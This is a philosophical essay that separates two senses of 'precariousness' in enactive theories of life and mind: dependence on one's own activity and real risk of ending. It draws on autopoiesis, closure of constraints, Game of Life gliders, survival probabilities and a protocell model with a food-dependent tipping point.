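# Two meanings of precariousness: depending on one's own activity and being at real risk of ending

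## What is in dispute when a system is called precarious?

Enactive philosophers use the term "precariousness" for the insecure way in which living things exist. Enactivism is a school of thought about life and mind that grew out of biology and cognitive science, and its followers appeal to precariousness to explain why anything matters to an organism. Sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it, while nothing that happens to a stone is good or bad for the stone. The enactive explanation of this difference starts from the bacterium's precarious existence.

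"Precarious" can mean that a system would stop if its own activity stopped, or that it is at real risk of ending. Organisms in the wild usually fit both descriptions, which is probably one reason why writers switch between them. A microbe in a laboratory flask, or a machine in a locked and air-conditioned building, may fit only one, and then it matters which one the argument relies on.

### A cell that rebuilds its own membrane

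A living cell has a membrane, a thin skin that lets some molecules through and holds others in. Inside it run chemical reactions, some of which produce the catalysts that speed them up. In *The Enactive Approach*, a 2014 handbook chapter, the enactivists Di Paolo and Thompson describe how the membrane and the reactions sustain each other. Without the membrane, the catalysts would drift apart, and the reactions would run at a very different rate or not at all. The membrane in turn needs repair, and the cell's own metabolism produces the components for it. The cell takes food and energy from outside, but it does the continual rebuilding itself.

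The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this kind of organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps regenerating those processes and the boundary that separates it from its surroundings.

In *Living Ways of Sense Making*, Thompson (2011) argues that life takes more than autopoiesis, or self-production. Vesicles, which are tiny chemical bubbles, produce their own membrane and can even mend a rupture in it, but they have no internal metabolism and cannot adjust to their surroundings as a bacterium can. Thompson therefore holds that a living system must also register whether its conditions are getting better or worse and regulate itself accordingly. Enactivists call this capacity adaptivity.

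### Life, mind and stakes

Orthodox cognitive scientists think the mind works by forming representations of the world and computing with them. Enactivists, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reject the idea that these activities are central to cognition. They start instead with a living body that keeps itself going and can be helped or harmed by its surroundings.

Thompson's example is a swimming bacterium that senses changes in the concentration of sucrose. It holds its course while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it tumbles at random until it finds a direction in which the concentration rises again. Sucrose is food for the bacterium, and more of it is better than less, because of how the bacterium lives, not because of anything in the structure of the molecule. Enactivists call this way of relating to the world sense-making, and they think meaning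 starts with it, in organisms that have no brain.

Critics doubt that any of this does away with representation. In a comment on Thompson's blog post *The Enactive Approach*, which briefly states the same ideas, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini objected that nobody denies that a cognitive system is coupled to its environment, and that internal models explain the coupling. Thompson answered that talk of representation explains nothing until someone has a rigorous theory of how brain activity comes to mean anything. They did not settle the matter, but the claim about food does not seem to depend on it, since sucrose could be good for a bacterium whether or not the bacterium represents sucrose.

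A system has stakes when things can go well or badly for the system itself, not just for its makers or users. Running out of oil wrecks a car's engine, but on any ordinary view the loss is the owner's. A bacterium that runs out of sugar has no owner, so if there is a loss, it is the bacterium's own.

Stakes matter to people who ask whether a machine could have feelings, because feelings seem to involve them. Pain is bad for the animal in pain, and relief is good for it. If a feeling has to be good or bad for the one who has it, then a machine for which nothing can go well or badly is a poor candidate for having feelings. But a system might have stakes and still feel nothing. Thompson treats the inwardness of living things as only a precursor to consciousness, and he does not think single-celled organisms have cognition in the sense of being directed towards objects.

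Enactivists have turned this into an argument about computers. In *Life is precious because it is precarious*, Froese holds that computational theories of mind fail because they cannot deal with meaning, and that a meaningful perspective belongs to an individual with the potential to die. *Life as Plasmas* (2026), which considers what it would take for a physical system such as a dusty plasma (an ionised gas containing dust grains) to count as autonomous, presents a more recent version and credits it to Lerchner. Suppose a computer runs a model of a self-maintaining network. The model moves from one state to the next because voltages in the hardware cross thresholds, not because of any threat of dissolution. According to this argument, the existential stake is therefore missing, however faithfully the programmer has copied the living network's pattern.

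### A bacterium and a vase

Whether that argument works depends on which threat is supposed to be missing, and "precarious" has two meanings here. In the dependence sense, a system is precarious if it, or the processes that make it up, would stop without the system's own activity. In the risk sense, a system is precarious if it has a real chance of ending within a stated time in its actual surroundings.

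Suppose a bacterium is in a flask of nutrient broth with no antibiotics or viruses, and a technician keeps the temperature steady and tops up the sugar. The bacterium is in little danger over the next few minutes. But it is constantly taking in sugar, replacing worn molecules and repairing its membrane. If it stopped doing this for good, it would run down and eventually fall apart, even in the same broth. It is therefore precarious in the dependence sense but hardly at all in the risk sense.

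A vase that stands partly over the edge of a shelf, in a room where children play ball, is precarious only in the risk sense. It may well be in pieces by the evening, but fired clay holds together without any effort by the vase, so there is no activity whose stopping would bring the vase to an end.

A system's risk of ending can change without changing whether it depends on its own activity. Moving the vase to the middle of the shelf removes most of the danger but leaves the vase itself unchanged. Adding an antibiotic to the flask puts the bacterium in great danger, but it already had to keep working in order to exist. The two senses also call for different evidence. To test for dependence, an experimenter would interrupt the system's activity or work out what would follow from an interruption. To assess risk, an experimenter would leave the system as it is and estimate how often similar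 systems in similar places end within an hour or a year.

Comparing the vase with a cell does not show which sense of precariousness matters for stakes. The vase lacks metabolism, adaptivity and nearly everything else that enactivists find in a cell, so we cannot tell which of these absences explains why it has nothing to lose. The example therefore does not establish that danger is irrelevant to stakes.

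"Dependence sense" and "risk sense" are labels for an analytic distinction, and no one in the literature defends one sense against the other. Enactivists who have analysed the concept have divided it differently. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish three types of fragility: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. They illustrate them with a glider in the Game of Life, a small pattern that travels across a grid as its squares switch on and off by a fixed rule. For each type they ask which aspects of the system its definition fixes from the outset and which aspects emerge, and so can disintegrate without ongoing maintenance. This need for maintenance is close to the dependence sense, and is separate from how likely the glider is to run into something on the grid.

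### Both senses in the same texts

The ambiguity matters because writers on precariousness have not simply chosen one meaning and kept to it. Di Paolo and Thompson come close. They note that all material processes are precarious if one waits long enough, but they set that idea aside. They use the word to mean that a process in a self-sustaining network "will stop or run down" without the network's support. This is the dependence sense, and it does not involve probabilities, so a network could meet the condition even in very safe surroundings.

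A few paragraphs later, Di Paolo and Thompson describe basic cognition as arising from the need to maintain an identity that is "constantly facing the possibility of disintegration". This suggests danger, but it can also be read as a vivid way of saying that the system would disintegrate if it ever stopped working. The chapter offers some support for this milder reading. Di Paolo and Thompson also write that a precarious system is always decaying and has to "buy time", and they explain both remarks by saying that each component process tends to stop when the others do not support it. Still, a reader who sees only the sentence about disintegration will picture an organism under threat, which does not fit the relatively safe bacterium in its flask.

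Thompson's 2011 essay also moves between the two senses. He introduces precarious conditions by asking the reader to imagine being as small as a bacterium and knocked off course by water molecules from every side, but then defines them by what happens to a process without its supporting network. As examples, he describes breaking open a cell, whose contents then diffuse into a molecular soup, and taking an ant out of its colony, after which it eventually dies. Elsewhere he describes a self that must renew itself in a "changing and challenging environment", and quotes Hans Jonas, the philosopher who tied the value of life to its mortality, on living forms "precariously balanced between being and not-being". Whether an environment is challenging depends on where an organism happens to live, whereas the diffusion of a broken cell's contents has to do with how the organism is put together.

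Other authors more clearly favour one of the two meanings. *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) restates enactive ideas in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the arrows between things. It treats precariousness as the property that the whole system cannot exist if any of the supporting relations inside it fails. This is a stricter form of dependence than the one described by Di Paolo and Thompson, who speak of a process in the network stopping, not of the whole network collapsing when any one link is lost. Virgo (2016), in *Enactivism and the Origins of Life*, glosses precariousness as "the possibility of death". He finds a rudimentary form of it in hurricanes and sand dunes, and he thinks the origin of life is partly a question of how physical systems progress in precariousness.

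Virgo's gloss is the closest of these to the risk sense, but it is ambiguous. "Possibility" can mean that a thing is able to die, or that it may well die soon. The bacterium in the flask is able to die at any time, however slim its chance of dying in the next minute. Froese is ambiguous in a similar way, writing that death is a potential intrinsic to biological existence, and that life matters to an individual because it must constantly create the conditions of its own existence. The second claim is about dependence. The first may follow from the second, if anything that has to keep making itself can also fail to, or it may add a requirement of real danger. The choice between these readings makes little practical difference for organisms outside the laboratory, because they have to work to stay alive and are also in danger of dying.

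The meaning of "no threat of dissolution" matters a great deal for the computer model in *Life as Plasmas*. If the phrase means that the hardware is safe, an engineer could supply the threat by putting the computer somewhere dangerous, such as the edge of a shelf, but hardly anyone would accept that this gives the modelled network a stake. If it means that the hardware would go on switching whether or not the modelled network held together, moving the computer changes nothing, and the engineer would have to build a different kind of machine. The paper's argument is about what drives each step of the computation, which favours the second reading, but the word "threat" fits the first more naturally.

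Nobody can say what precariousness does for a system without first answering three questions. The first is whether a system can depend on its own activity without being at real risk of ending. If it can, the second is which of these two conditions, if either, gives a system something at stake. The third is whether engineers who build a machine to last, or store its state so that they can reset it, weaken its dependence on its own activity or only reduce its risk of ending.

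## What does it mean for existence to depend on one's own activity?

Enactivists call a system autonomous if it is both operationally closed and precarious. Di Paolo and Thompson explain the two terms by describing how a scientist could test whether a system is autonomous by removing things and seeing what stops. The steps of this test also show what precariousness means in the sense of depending on one's own activity.

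### Finding out what keeps what going

The scientist first chooses some processes to watch, perhaps the temperature of her laboratory or the speed of a chemical reaction. Her choice depends on her interests and instruments. She then interferes with one process at a time and notes what happens to the others.

Some of her interventions change another process without stopping it. If she changes the thermostat setting, the air conditioning still regulates the room, but at a different temperature. Di Paolo and Thompson call this a contextual effect. If she unplugs the air conditioning, the regulation stops, so the air conditioning is an enabling condition for it. In general, process A enables process B if removing A makes B stop. Whether A enables B depends on the circumstances. If the building had a backup unit that came on whenever the first failed, unplugging the first would not stop the regulation.

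The scientist draws a circle for each process, and an arrow from A to B whenever A enables B. After enough experiments, she may find a group in which every process enables at least one other member and is enabled by at least one other member. Such a group is an operationally closed network. She chose which processes to watch, but she has no say in whether they form such a network. She may later discover that the group is larger than she thought, but the smaller group was still closed.

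A closed network still needs things from outside. Plants need sunlight to photosynthesise, but the sun would shine without plants, so it is not part of the plant's network. A network can also have by-products that do nothing to sustain it.

A living cell's membrane and metabolism form such a network, in which each enables the other. The membrane's enabling role is slightly less certain than it looks. Di Paolo and Thompson allow that losing the membrane might only change the rate of the reactions, and by their own test a change of rate is just a contextual effect. Applying the test therefore requires deciding how slow a reaction must get before it counts as having stopped.

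### Why closure is not enough

Di Paolo and Thompson think that closure alone is too easy to achieve. Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid like the Game of Life in which each square's next state depends on its neighbours. Once the grid settles into equilibrium, each square keeps its state because the others keep theirs, and these dependencies form a closed network. To exclude trivial cases like this, they add the condition of precariousness, which requires that a process in the network stop or run down once it loses the network's support.

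This condition may not exclude every automaton. In the Game of Life, a lit square stays lit only if two or three of the eight squares around it are lit. Four lit squares in a diamond around an unlit one, on an otherwise empty grid, form a pattern that never changes, because each touches two of the others at its corners. But if someone puts out one of the four, its two neighbours go out at the next step, and a step later the whole pattern has gone. The four squares therefore form a closed network, and none would stay lit without it. The grid and the rule need no upkeep, which is probably why the pattern seems trivial, but the condition concerns only the processes inside the network.

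### When outside support takes over

Di Paolo and Thompson argue that the condition is not redundant, because B may continue without the whole network even if stopping A, one of the network's processes, stops B. The scientist may not have found all the arrows. Several arrows into one circle may mean that the process needs all of its supports at once, or that any of several combinations would do. Removing the whole network also changes the circumstances in which she drew the arrows. If a process then continues only because of outside support, it is not precarious.

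A reaction could belong to a closed network without being precarious. Suppose that one of a cell's reactions makes material for the membrane and needs a catalyst that the cell produces. The broth around the cell contains the same catalyst and the same raw materials, but the membrane keeps them out. If a biochemist blocks the cell's own catalyst while the membrane is intact, the reaction stops, so she draws an arrow from the catalyst to the reaction. If she breaks the whole cell open, its catalyst and membrane are both lost, but the catalyst in the broth can now reach the raw materials and the reaction continues.

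Outside help makes a process less precarious only if it could stand in for the network. A technician who tops up the sugar for a bacterium in a flask does not make its metabolism less precarious. The network needs sugar, as a plant needs sunlight, but sugar alone would not keep the metabolism going once the cell had burst.

Di Paolo and Thompson are not quite clear about how much outside support to consider. They write that a precarious process must stop "whatever the complex configuration of enabling conditions", which might mean that no conceivable support could keep it going. Hardly any reaction in a cell would then qualify, since biochemists routinely run single reactions in test tubes. But Di Paolo and Thompson also speak of "the circumstances created by the absence of the network", which limits the test to support that would actually be there. The second reading seems better. It implies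 that a system's surroundings can affect its precariousness in the dependence sense too, even if nothing inside the system changes. The dependence sense concerns which processes the surroundings would keep going without the network, while the risk sense concerns how likely the surroundings are to destroy the system.

### Buying time

Di Paolo and Thompson have a good reason to set aside the eventual decay of everything material, because if that were enough for precariousness, the condition would exclude nothing and add nothing to closure. They ask what difference the network makes to a process. A reaction in a cell would eventually end even with the network in place, so the answer needs a timescale, which they do not give. The condition could sensibly require that the process stop much sooner without the network than with it. If a reaction that normally lasts for days stops within minutes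 after the cell bursts, the network accounts for nearly all of its duration.

A system that is precarious in this sense has to "buy time". Di Paolo and Thompson call this a double negation, because the system's processes counteract one another's tendency to stop. They contrast it with the usual picture, in which every organic process makes a positive contribution to life, and point out that any one of these processes would kill the organism if it ran unchecked. The system therefore cannot rest and needs a continual supply of energy and matter. They also conclude that precariousness can never be fully captured in functional terms, because it is a lack of permanence. This claim matters mainly for machines.

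*Pregnant Agencies* holds that organisms are precarious mainly because they must both produce themselves and keep themselves distinct from their surroundings, and too much of either would destroy the other. It gives decay a smaller role because any system that lasts only while energy flows through it tends to decay, even a candle flame. A cell would starve if it sealed itself off completely and dissolve if it let everything through, so it has to keep acting to maintain a balance. This is still precariousness in the dependence sense, since a cell that stopped balancing would end, but it involves a kind of activity that Di Paolo and Thompson's definition does not mention.

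### Which activity counts as the system's own

In their definition, the activity is the enabling network's own. A cell could keep its membrane and metabolism going in this way without moving or registering how well it was doing.

Adaptivity is a further capacity, which Di Paolo introduced in 2005. Gaul quotes the definition in *Biological Organisation and Viability* (2025), an undergraduate thesis supervised by Beer. It relies on viability, the range of internal states and surroundings in which a system can keep going. In some circumstances, an adaptive system can tell whether it is heading towards or away from the edge of this range, and can act to turn back before reaching it. Di Paolo and Thompson attribute adaptivity only to "certain autonomous systems", so a system could be autonomous, and therefore precarious, without being adaptive.

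Some corrections need no regulator. *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) gives the example of a cell whose metabolism speeds up and raises the pressure inside. The higher pressure makes the membrane let waste out faster, and the pressure falls again. Following the theorists of biology Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, Nave calls this constitutive stability, because the parts that make up the network stabilize one another through their normal activity. On Moreno and Mossio's account, regulation requires parts that can stay inactive without harming the cell and become active when conditions change, as some repressed genes do.

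Outward behaviour, such as swimming towards sugar, is a different case, because a bacterium in an evenly mixed broth gains nothing by swimming but its metabolism still has to run. Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that the two are connected. In some species, chemicals that excite the same sensors as food but cannot be metabolised do not attract the bacteria. When experimenters block the metabolism of one attractant, the bacteria stop moving towards it but still move towards others. Egbert and colleagues reproduced several such effects in a model where metabolism, represented as a cycle of self-catalysing reactions, modulates how the bacterium moves. In these cases metabolism affects swimming, but metabolism depends on swimming only in places where a bacterium that stayed put would starve.

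There are also doubts about adaptivity. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, point out that the survival of a glider in the Game of Life can depend on squares too far away to affect it yet, so it cannot sense how close it is to its limits. This does not rule out adaptivity, as they acknowledge, because a system can respond to something that is only correlated with danger. For example, a bacterium can track sucrose without having to detect how close it is to death.

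Gaul objects more radically that the full description of the conditions in which a system survives already includes everything the system would do to save itself. An adaptive system is therefore on a safe course from the start and never moves to it from a fatal one. It seems to rescue itself only if an observer picks out one part as the regulator and asks what the rest would have done alone. That is true, but Di Paolo and Thompson's whole procedure consists of such comparisons. A biologist could disable a bacterium's sensors, leave its metabolism intact and see whether it dies where normal bacteria live. She would choose which part to disable, just as she chose which processes to watch when she looked for closure, but she would not decide whether the bacterium survived.

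### From the parts to the whole

Di Paolo and Thompson's condition concerns what happens to a process when the network stops. Whether the whole system survives also depends on what happens to the network when a process stops, and closure does not settle this. Suppose that A and B enable each other, and so do C and D, but neither pair enables the other. Each process enables another and is enabled by another, so the four meet the condition for closure, but stopping A stops only B. An older definition, quoted in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, also requires the processes to form a recognisable unity, which would presumably rule out two unconnected pairs.

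The failure of any one process can bring down the whole network only if every process depends, directly or indirectly, on every other. Each dependence must also still hold after the earlier processes have stopped, which backups can prevent. Real cells survive the loss of many single reactions, so the stricter category-theory version of precariousness, on which losing any one link ends the whole, would probably exclude most organisms.

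We must also decide what counts as the end of the system. If a system is only its running network, it ends by definition when the network stops. The claim becomes informative once we say what would be left and whether the activity could start again. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2026) mentions dormant organisms that revive after their metabolism has almost ceased. These organisms have not ended while dormant. The same decision arises in the Game of Life, where Beer and colleagues count a glider as gone as soon as anything disrupts its organisation. They note that its limits would shift if a glider that immediately re-formed counted as having survived.

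Some enactivists avoid the step from parts to whole by defining autonomy for the whole system. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* quotes a definition in which the system's processes "actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious circumstances". But "precarious" describes the circumstances here, and a reader could easily take it to mean "dangerous".

### What is built in and what needs upkeep

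In the Game of Life, a pattern can break up, but the grid it sits on needs no upkeep. The three kinds of fragility that Beer and Di Paolo distinguish (systemic, processual and thermodynamic) all depend on this contrast.

Beer and colleagues later specified that a system is systemically precarious only if its identity emerges from some underlying material into which it can decay. A glider meets this requirement because the squares and the rule remain after it breaks up. Judging by their names, one of the other two types seems to concern the stopping of single processes, which Di Paolo and Thompson's condition describes, and the other a structure's dependence on a flow of energy.

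Many computer models of cells lack systemic precariousness. As McShaffrey and colleagues explain, the modeller declares that a cell exists and adds a rule for when it dies, such as when its supply of ATP, the molecule that powers most of its work, drops below a threshold. They call such limits extrinsic, whereas intrinsic limits follow from how the system is organised. Gaul observes that a system with extrinsic limits need not be capable of falling apart. The modelled cell "dies" because the program applies a rule, and the variables that represented it could have kept changing.

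Real cells also depend on things they do not have to maintain. A bacterium rebuilds its enzymes, but it does not keep its carbon atoms in existence. Since this is true of every system, the useful question is how much of its own structure a system has to maintain.

### Nave's objection and the closure of constraints

Nave thinks Di Paolo and Thompson leave out too much of that structure. She asks us to imagine a robot that plays swingball, a garden game in which players hit a ball tied to a pole. The ball keeps circling only because the robot hits it, and the robot swings its arm only when the ball comes past. Each process would stop without the other, so the two form a closed and precarious network. If the robot also adjusts its stroke to the wind, it begins to look adaptive. Nave does not accept that the robot is autonomous, and she thinks tornadoes and the water cycle show the same weakness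 in the definition.

Nave identifies two differences between the robot's game and an organism. First, the hitting and swinging do nothing to secure the electricity they need. Second, the robot and the pole stay intact when the power fails, so the game can resume when it returns. A cell's enzymes and membrane are unstable, and they last only because the metabolism they make possible keeps repairing and replacing them. In the swingball game, activity depends on activity, but in a cell the structure depends on activity too. She argues that Di Paolo and Thompson's definition misses this mutual dependence because it treats structure as a fixed background.

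The objection is part of a larger dispute about the free energy principle, a theory that explains the persistence of living things by their tendency to avoid surprising states. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) argued that the principle is in tension with enactive theory. Nave agrees, but she thinks enactivists' definition of autonomy makes it hard for them to explain why a pair of coupled pendulums should not count as autonomous.

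Her alternative comes from Moreno, Mossio and the theoretical biologist Maël Montévil. They define a constraint as something that acts on a process but stays unchanged for as long as the process takes. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up, because the reaction leaves it intact. Over a longer period the enzyme wears out, and the cell has to make a new one. Ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, act as constraints on that process, and they wear out too. A set of constraints is closed if each constraint in it depends directly on at least one other, and at least one other depends on it.

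Closure of constraints has the same form as Di Paolo and Thompson's closure, in that each element depends on another and enables another, but the elements are now structures that the system has to rebuild. Nave illustrates how demanding this requirement is with an automated digger that cuts a channel through poor soil. Water runs down the channel and turns a wheel, which powers the digger, and the digger has to keep clearing the channel because the sides keep collapsing. The channel depends on the activity that it makes possible. But the digger and the wheel would survive without that activity, and nothing in the arrangement repairs them, so their constraints are not closed. A tornado does not meet the requirement either, because it maintains only a single pattern of flow and has no influence over the weather that feeds it. In a cell, by contrast, the membrane preserves the conditions that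 the enzymes need, and the enzymes help to rebuild the membrane.

*Modeling non-dual awareness via constraint closure* describes a more recent version of Nave's account, which sorts constraints by how closely they are tied to the flow of energy and matter. In her terms, the precarious constraints are those most closely tied to this flow, such as metabolic cycles and the voltage across a membrane.

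One might object that a closure of constraints is just another closure of processes, because constraints are only slow processes. Nave accepts that constraints are slow processes and thinks her account works because of this. An enzyme, for example, stays fixed during the reaction it speeds up but can change over the life of the cell. She criticizes enactivists for leaving the slow processes out of the network.

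Di Paolo and Thompson can give a partial answer, because they explicitly describe the membrane as a precarious process. On their approach, the scientist could also draw a circle for the persistence of the robot's arm. She would find that the arm persists after the game has stopped, so it lies outside the network, just as the sun lies outside the plant's. Their procedure can therefore distinguish a membrane from a metal arm, but it would still classify the hitting and the swinging as a closed and precarious network with outside support. To exclude the game, they would have to add Nave's requirement that a system rebuild every structure that links one of its parts to another.

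Dormant organisms are a difficult case for Nave. She quotes the philosopher Daniel Nicholson, who holds that organisms must constantly regenerate themselves, but some organisms can dry out and do almost nothing for years. Nave treats them as borderline cases of life. They suggest that we should separate how long a structure lasts when idle from whether the system's activity rebuilds it. A dried-out organism may last for years and a metal arm for decades, which is only a difference of degree. But the organism resumes rebuilding itself when it revives, whereas the robot never repairs its arm, however long it plays.

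## What does it mean for ending to be a real risk?

A claim that something is at risk of ending is incomplete unless we specify a time span, a range of surroundings and what counts as the end. For example, a dried-out organism in a sealed jar may be safer than an active one in a pond, even though it does almost nothing to keep itself going. How much danger it faces depends on the jar, how long it stays there and whether we count it as already dead.

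### The time span

Suppose a microbe that is alive in the morning always has a 1 per cent chance of dying that day. Statisticians call this chance of ending per unit of time the hazard. The microbe has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each day, so its chance of surviving 30 days is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent, and its chance of surviving a year is less than 3 per cent. People who disagree about whether this microbe is safe may just have different periods in mind.

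If time runs continuously and the hazard at time s is h(s), the chance of surviving to time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds),

which becomes e^(−ht) when the hazard is constant. The hazard need not be constant. A second microbe might be in no danger for 29 days and then meet an antibiotic that kills 26 per cent of its kind. It has the same chance of surviving the month as the first microbe, but no risk of dying in the first week.

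Almost nothing is safe over a long enough period. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, study models in which an organism dies when it crosses some limit. Without randomness, the organism survives for ever from some starting states and dies after a finite time from others. With random disturbances, it dies after a finite time from every state. McShaffrey and Beer suggest that we can still compare expected lifespans. When the noise is low or moderate, the sharp line between safe and fatal states blurs into a band across which the expected lifespan changes steeply, so some states remain much safer than others.

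### The surroundings

In the Game of Life, a glider's risk of ending depends heavily on its surroundings. Beer and colleagues considered a patch of 78 squares, large enough to hold a glider and the squares that affect its next move. They counted about 144 quadrillion arrangements with a glider at the centre, and the glider survives the next step in about 183 trillion. If every arrangement were equally likely, its chance of surviving one step would be about 1 in 786. On an empty grid, the same glider travels for ever. The risk depends on which arrangements the glider is likely to meet, so neither case gives its "real" risk.

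Other organisms are part of the surroundings too. McShaffrey and Beer model two cells that affect each other's chemistry, and each cell dies if the concentration of its key molecule falls to 0.1 or rises to 10. On its own, the first cell drifts to one of these limits unless its concentration is exactly at a balance point of about 2.49. With the second cell beside it, the two can settle at concentrations of about 7.2 and 4.7. At a concentration of 7.2, the first cell could therefore survive beside the second but would certainly die without it.

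In the risk sense, a system's precariousness depends on its actual surroundings, including things in them that might change. If a bacterium lives in a flask that a technician keeps warm, its risk of dying this month depends partly on how likely she is to forget.

### What counts as the end

Biologists often disagree about when a cell has died. In necrosis, a cell's metabolism collapses and the cell swells, bursts and eventually calcifies. McShaffrey and colleagues describe a continuing debate about the stage at which death occurs. Researchers used to think that a cell was committed to apoptosis, a regulated form of self-destruction, once the outer membranes of its mitochondria became porous. More recent work found that a cell can recover if enough of its mitochondria survive to repopulate it. Two biologists watching the same cells could therefore report different death rates for the same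 hour.

In *A theoretical basis for cell deaths*, Himeoka, Horiguchi and Kobayashi (2024) define a cell as dead if no change in the activity of its enzymes, or in the chemicals outside it, could return it to one of a chosen set of living states. The biologist chooses states that clearly count as living, such as steady growth. If the chosen states are states of growth, a spore counts as alive, because it can usually start growing again.

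This definition resembles a common laboratory test, in which microbiologists spread cells on a plate and count a cell as living if it forms a colony within a set time. But Himeoka and colleagues set no time limit, and they assume that a cell will find a way back if there is one. A cell could therefore count as alive even if its only way back is a sequence of enzyme changes that it will never make. A cell with no way back counts as dead, even if its metabolism is as active as a living cell's. McShaffrey and Beer would call such a cell dying, because they treat dying as a process within life and death as the moment life ends.

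### Possible, under way or likely

Even when the time span, surroundings and end point are clear, saying that a system might end can express claims of different strength. The weakest is that some course of events would end the system, which is true even of a vase in the middle of a shelf. A stronger claim is that the system is tending towards its end, so that it will end if present conditions continue. A third is that the system is likely to end within the stated time, allowing for how conditions may change.

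A system can tend towards its end without being likely to reach it. A starving bacterium that can last a day will probably survive if food arrives every hour. A system can also be likely to end without currently tending towards its end. A well-fed bacterium is thriving under present conditions, but it has little chance of surviving the day if a technician is about to sterilise its flask.

In the risk sense, something is precarious only if it has a real chance of ending. That chance must be more than a bare possibility, but it may be well below 50 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of dying today is a serious risk for most purposes. How high the chance must be is a matter of judgement, and stating the probability is usually clearer than arguing about whether the risk is "real".

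### Ashby's limits

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby gave an early and influential account of survival. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he lists all the states in which a mouse is alive and considers some operation that changes its state. The mouse survives the operation if it always takes the mouse from one state on the list to another, so survival is a kind of stability. Ashby often defines the set of living states by "essential variables", which have to stay within "physiological" limits. One of his examples, which *Design for a Self-Regenerating Organization* repeats, is a kitten that adjusts its distance from a fire to keep warm without getting burnt. The kitten's temperature is presumably one of its essential variables.

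These limits mark where life ends. To work out the chance of reaching them, we would also need to know how the essential variables change and how often something disturbs them. Ashby does mention chance in the same book, where he writes that evolution has fashioned eyes, claws and shells to "maximise the chance of survival".

McShaffrey and Beer turn Ashby's picture into equations. An organism's state moves through a region of living states, and the organism dies when its state reaches the edge while moving outwards. They show that an organism can be heading for a safe resting state and still die on the way. In one of their models, a cell with too much of its key chemicals would settle at a healthy level if it had time, but the chemicals cross the upper limit first. So to know whether a system will survive, we need to know the path it will take as well as where it would settle.

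These limits are often extrinsic, meaning that a modeller stipulates them instead of deriving them from the system's organisation. McShaffrey and colleagues describe a detailed computer model of the bacterium *E. coli* in which a cell dies when a hole in its membrane exceeds a size the modellers chose. Because the rule for death is separate from the equations for the living cell, a cell exactly at an extrinsic limit can recover if the equations bring it back within the limit.

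This cannot happen with the intrinsic limits that Beer and colleagues derived for the glider. An arrangement lies on the boundary of the glider's survival because the rules of the game will destroy the glider at the next step. The same applies to chemistry. Suppose a cell's reactions speed up as the cell gets hotter, and above 57°C they produce waste faster than it can leave, so the cell bursts. The limit of 57°C follows from the cell's reactions, and a cell with different reactions would have a different limit.

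We can't judge how great the risk is from either kind of limit alone. A cell that bursts at 57°C is in little danger in a cold pond. But a modeller who puts an extrinsic limit in the wrong place can misjudge the risk, by counting cells as dead that would have recovered or counting cells as safe that are already bound to die.

### A protocell with a tipping point

The 57°C example comes from Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, who wanted a model whose limits came from its own chemistry. They imagine a protocell, a very simple cell-like system, and reduce its metabolism to two quantities. [A] is the concentration of the chemicals that make up its self-producing network, and [F] is the concentration of food. Two units of A and one of F combine to make three units of A. The reaction can also run backwards, and A slowly breaks down into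 waste. The concentration of A changes according to the equation

d[A]/dt = −kb[A]³/6 + kf[F][A]²/2 − kd[A].

The three terms stand for the backward reaction, the forward reaction and the breakdown into waste. Barandiaran and Egbert set kb to 0.45 and both kf and kd to 1.

If we hold [F] at 1.4, the right-hand side is zero when [A] = 0 or when 0.075[A]² − 0.7[A] + 1 = 0, which has the solutions 1.76 and 7.57. A cell that starts with [A] above 1.76 moves towards 7.57 and stays there, while one that starts below 1.76 runs down towards zero. The tipping point at 1.76 exists because the forward reaction needs two units of A to make a third, so when A is scarce the reaction slows down sharply and can't keep up with the breakdown. At high concentrations, the backward reaction stops [A] from growing without limit.

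As food decreases, the two living equilibria move closer together. They meet when [F] is about 1.09, and below that value every cell runs down, no matter how much A it starts with.

Barandiaran and Egbert use these results to divide the living states into regions. In the viable region, the cell will stay alive if its surroundings do not change. In the precarious region, it will die unless they change. In the terminal region, it will die no matter how they change. A cell with [A] = 3 and [F] = 1.4 is viable, because its [A] will rise to 7.57. A cell with [A] = 1.5 and the same food level is precarious. A cell with [A] = 7.57 also becomes precarious if its food level drops to 1.0, even though it still has plenty of A.

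The equation alone does not produce a terminal region, because a cell with [A] as low as 0.1 would recover if its food, [F], suddenly rose above about 20. Barandiaran and Egbert assume that [F] cannot rise that fast inside a real cell, for instance because the membrane lets in only so much food at a time. Where the terminal region begins depends on this limit.

They also find, for each point in the precarious region, the smallest steady increase in [F] that would bring the cell back to the viable region before it became terminal. They call the map of these increases the normative field. The cell needs a large increase when both A and food are scarce, because it has little time left, and a smaller one when it still has plenty of A. A sudden increase is easier to calculate. At [A] = 1.5, food would have to jump from 1.4 to just above 1.56, but at [A] = 0.5 it would have to jump to about 4.1.

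Barandiaran and Egbert then let the cell swim. In one version it looks for food as Thompson's bacterium does, but with some measurement error. In three typical runs from different distances, one cell swims towards the food but gets there too late and dies. Another starts in the precarious region, reaches the viable region after a wrong turn, leaves it again and finally returns. The third also survives. They call the part of the precarious region from which a cell's behaviour can save it "adaptive" and the rest "futile". The boundary between them depends on how fast the cell swims and where the food is.

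### Tending towards death and being likely to die

Barandiaran and Egbert's "precarious region" includes only states that tend towards death, so it belongs with the risk sense of precariousness, even though it has nearly the same name as the enactive condition that a process would stop without its network. Extra food can move a cell out of the region without changing the cell's chemistry. A cell at 7.57 with enough food is outside the region, although it still has to keep producing A.

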